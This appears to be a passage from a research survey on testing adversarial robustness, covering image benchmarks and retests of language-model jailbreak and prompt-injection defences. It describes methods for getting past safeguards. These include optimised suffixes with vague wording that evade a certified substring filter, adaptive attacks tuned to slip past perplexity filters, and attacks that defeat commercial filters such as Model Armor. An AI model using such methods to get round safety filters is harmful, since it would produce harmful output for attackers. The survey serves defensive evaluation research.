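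*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard that made this test a public standard. The leaderboard fixes the datasets and budgets, and its organisers run AutoAttack on each model themselves. AutoAttack flags results that appear unreliable. Other researchers can submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. An earlier project relied entirely on attacks from outside researchers but received too few.

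RobustBench excludes models that have zero gradients, contain random components or run an optimisation loop on each input. These exclusions closely match the three kinds of gradient masking from 2018. The leaderboard's comparisons are therefore reliable partly because it leaves out the defences that are hardest to test, a bias its organisers acknowledge. *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness, but criticises it for including no ordinary models as a baseline. Robust models remain clearly less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images, especially on CIFAR-100.

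In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that researchers had begun to treat the five warning signs of gradient masking as a conclusive test. A defence can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients.

### Retests of language model defences

Soon after the first strong attacks on chat models, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) warned in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that research on language models was about to repeat these mistakes. They asked defenders to state which part of the prompt the attacker controls, how many tokens the attacker may change, what output counts as a success and whether the attacker can alter embeddings. Small differences in these conditions can change a result considerably.

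Schwinn and colleagues' example was a defence with a certificate, published a month after Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The defence splits a prompt into all its possible substrings and uses a second language model to check whether any of them is harmful. GCG adds a suffix to a harmful request, so the request itself is always one of the substrings. The defence must therefore detect these attacks at least as often as the second model detects harmful requests. Schwinn and colleagues replaced the harmful words in a request with vague ones and optimised a suffix to supply the missing meaning. The second model did not classify any substring as harmful, and the chat model complied with the request.

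This took them less than a day. The certificate was still correct, but it covered only attackers who leave the harmful request in the prompt. This single example shows a gap in the threat model but doesn't establish a failure rate.

In a much larger test, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. None was robust. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The team checked the successful attacks by hand, so mistakes by an automatic judge do not explain the difference. They warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because the test procedure differed for each one.

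In the 2024 comparison of embedding and text attacks, three text attacks never succeeded against Llama 3 with circuit breakers. Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100% success rate against circuit breakers with ordinary text. The earlier attacks therefore probably failed more because they were weak than because there were no harmful prompts to find.

Three of the twelve defences trained the model on adversarial examples, and all three failed. Nasr and colleagues compare this with early adversarial training on images, which failed when it used fixed or weak attacks instead of attacks optimised inside the training loop. The twelve did not include continuous adversarial training (CAT), the closest language-model counterpart of the image defence that survived the 2018 retest, and it is still unknown whether CAT would survive a similar retest.

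The retests also suggest that the best attackers differ between the fields. On images, a simple program finds adversarial examples far more effectively than a person can. On a subset of the language defences, an automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while participants in a public competition succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans, since more than 500 people took part and a case counted as a success if any one of them succeeded. Even so, a language defence that survives automated attacks may still fail against people.

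### Why language defences are harder to test

Rando and colleagues argue that better habits alone will not fix these evaluations, because problems with language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems with image models.

The first difficulty is that researchers have not agreed on what an attacker may change. Counting every prompt that leads to harmful output as an attack would be too broad, because it would include a prompt that contains a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, which reveals no new weakness. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model. This would make attacking an image classifier trivial, because the attacker could train it to give wrong labels.

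When the set of possible attacks is unbounded, defenders can train on known attacks or add filters, but they cannot state exactly which attacks these defences will stop.

The language models that judge the output may also be vulnerable to attack, and their scores can be biased towards some defences. For example, a defence that filters the model's output with a classifier similar to the judge will block the replies that the judge would have marked as harmful. It will therefore score almost perfectly, even if the classifier and the judge miss the same harmful replies.

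The choice of judge can also make models appear to differ when they may not. When Niloy and Rahaman judged attacks by searching replies for refusal phrases, attacks appeared to succeed 16.8% of the time against Llama 3 8B and 40.8% against Llama 3.1 8B. With a language model as judge, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. They have not validated either judge.

Companies update closed models without announcing it and add other safeguards around them. A researcher who retests a closed chat service may therefore be testing a different model, a different filter or both, whereas anyone with a copy of an image classifier from 2018 can attack the same model again. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but they see little improvement in worst-case security, since most models still produce harmful output under some attack.

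### The case for smaller problems

Rando and colleagues recommend studying problems small enough to measure when the aim is scientific understanding, though they think demonstrating a clear and immediate danger can be useful even without an exact definition of harm. Schwinn and colleagues also favoured simple shared benchmarks, at least while attacks on text remained inefficient.

Researchers could build such a problem from existing work. One early benchmark requires the model to produce an exact string, so it needs no judge. A limit on the number of added tokens would define the set of allowed changes. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) proposed limiting how many times the attacker may run the model. If researchers applied all three rules to models anyone can download, they could compare defences much as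 RobustBench does.

Developers may fit their defences to the benchmark, as Schwinn and colleagues concede. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. But this evidence mostly concerns fixed lists of prompts. RobustBench searches for new adversarial examples against each model under fixed rules, so a defender cannot pass by learning to recognise old ones.

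A text benchmark of this kind would need a dependable automatic attack, and Nasr and colleagues consider their own automated methods less reliable than PGD on images. Tests in which a successful attack is known to exist could show how often an automatic attack fails to find one. Defending against attacks on a small problem would not make a chat model secure, but repeated failure to do so would suggest that the larger problem cannot yet be solved.

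### Detecting adversarial images

A detector is meant to recognise adversarial inputs and reject them, which looks easier than handling them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors of adversarial images and defeated them all. One was a separate neural network that caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it.

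To get past it, Carlini and Wagner treated the classifier and the detector as one classifier with an extra label, "adversarial". The score of the extra label was

(Z_D(x) + 1) · max Z_F(x)

where Z_F(x) stands for the classifier's scores and Z_D(x) for the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the image. If the classifier's highest score is 10 and the detector's score is 0.5, the extra label scores 15 and wins. If the detector's score is −0.5, the extra label scores 5 and loses. An ordinary attack that aims for one of the original labels therefore has to fool both networks. It succeeded every time, and the average length of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

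Against white-box attacks of this kind, five of the ten detectors gave no extra robustness and three gave only a little. The remaining two helped only on simple datasets.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, found a theoretical reason for such failures. Suppose a system accepts every unaltered image and labels it correctly, and either labels correctly or rejects any version changed by at most ε. One could then build a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2:

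1. Given an altered image, search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts. The original image is within that distance, so at least one exists.
2. Return the label of the accepted image. It is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label must be correct.

The search takes far too much computation to be practical, but it provides a check on published claims. For 12 of 14 detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any known one, so those claims were probably too optimistic.

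This argument requires that each input have a correct label and that the size of the change be limited. Jailbreaks meet neither condition, so the theorem does not show that filters for chat models must fail.

### A filter that seemed to work better on text

Jain and colleagues tested whether detection would be more useful for language. They tried a perplexity filter, the defence that also worked against text attacks on Chameleon. For a prompt of n tokens,

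log perplexity = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. The filter blocks prompts above a threshold. A stricter version also checks short stretches of text, or windows. If a prompt has 20 ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.1 each and 20 nonsense tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each, its overall perplexity is about 316. A ten-token window inside the nonsense has a perplexity of 10,000, so it is much easier to catch.

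Jain and colleagues set the thresholds so that a standard set of plain harmful requests would pass. On five chat models, at most 1% of the GCG prompts passed the basic filter, and none of those tested passed the windowed filter.

They then tried an adaptive attack that added perplexity to the attacker's loss. With a weight of 0.1 on perplexity, the attack almost always passed the basic filter but passed the windowed filter only about 20% of the time. With a higher weight, it worked no better than a plain harmful request. The length of the suffix also mattered:

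| Suffix length | Attack success rate | Share passing the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

If an attack's success were independent of whether it passed the filter, about 17% of the ten-token attacks would do both. An optimiser working on images would probably do both easily. Jain and colleagues therefore suggested that filtering might be a stronger defence for text than it had been for images. They left open whether this was because of the filter itself or because the optimisers available in 2023 were weak.

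The windowed filter also flagged about 9% of ordinary requests, too many to reject outright. The researchers suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences or using the flags to help identify malicious users.

Another option is to check the model's output, which *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) called a very strong baseline where harmful output is easy to identify. The survey also noted the objection that extra layers may only delay a determined attacker, and recommended testing such defences with adaptive attacks.

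### Filters in deployed systems

Evidence from developers supports the narrower explanation, that the early filter did well because of the attacks it faced. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text. Attackers could therefore use attacks that produced readable text from the start, and did not need an optimiser that could make nonsense look fluent. The paper also warns of false alarms, since code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity too.

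Filters trained to recognise malicious prompts did not solve the problem either. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested included four such filters, one of them Google's commercial product Model Armor. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks.

The automated attacker had access to each detector's confidence score, which a deployed service can hide, so these rates may overstate the risk from an ordinary user. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Rando and colleagues agree that layered defences have clearly protected users, but warn that outsiders cannot rigorously test such complex and opaque systems.

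Text filters have failed under adaptive attack much as image detectors did. Text filters may still be more useful in practice, because the operator of a chat service can keep a filter secret and watch for repeated attempts. Researchers testing an image detector, by contrast, usually assume that the attacker knows everything about it.

Deployed systems provide almost no evidence about whether attention itself makes a model more or less robust. When a chat service refuses a request, the cause may be the model's training, an input filter or an output filter, and the user usually cannot tell which. The filter may be a transformer too, as three of the four detectors were, so a successful attack may have got past two transformers. A fall in attack success between two dates may come from a new filter rather than a change in the model. No convolutional chat service with the same training and filters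 exists for comparison.
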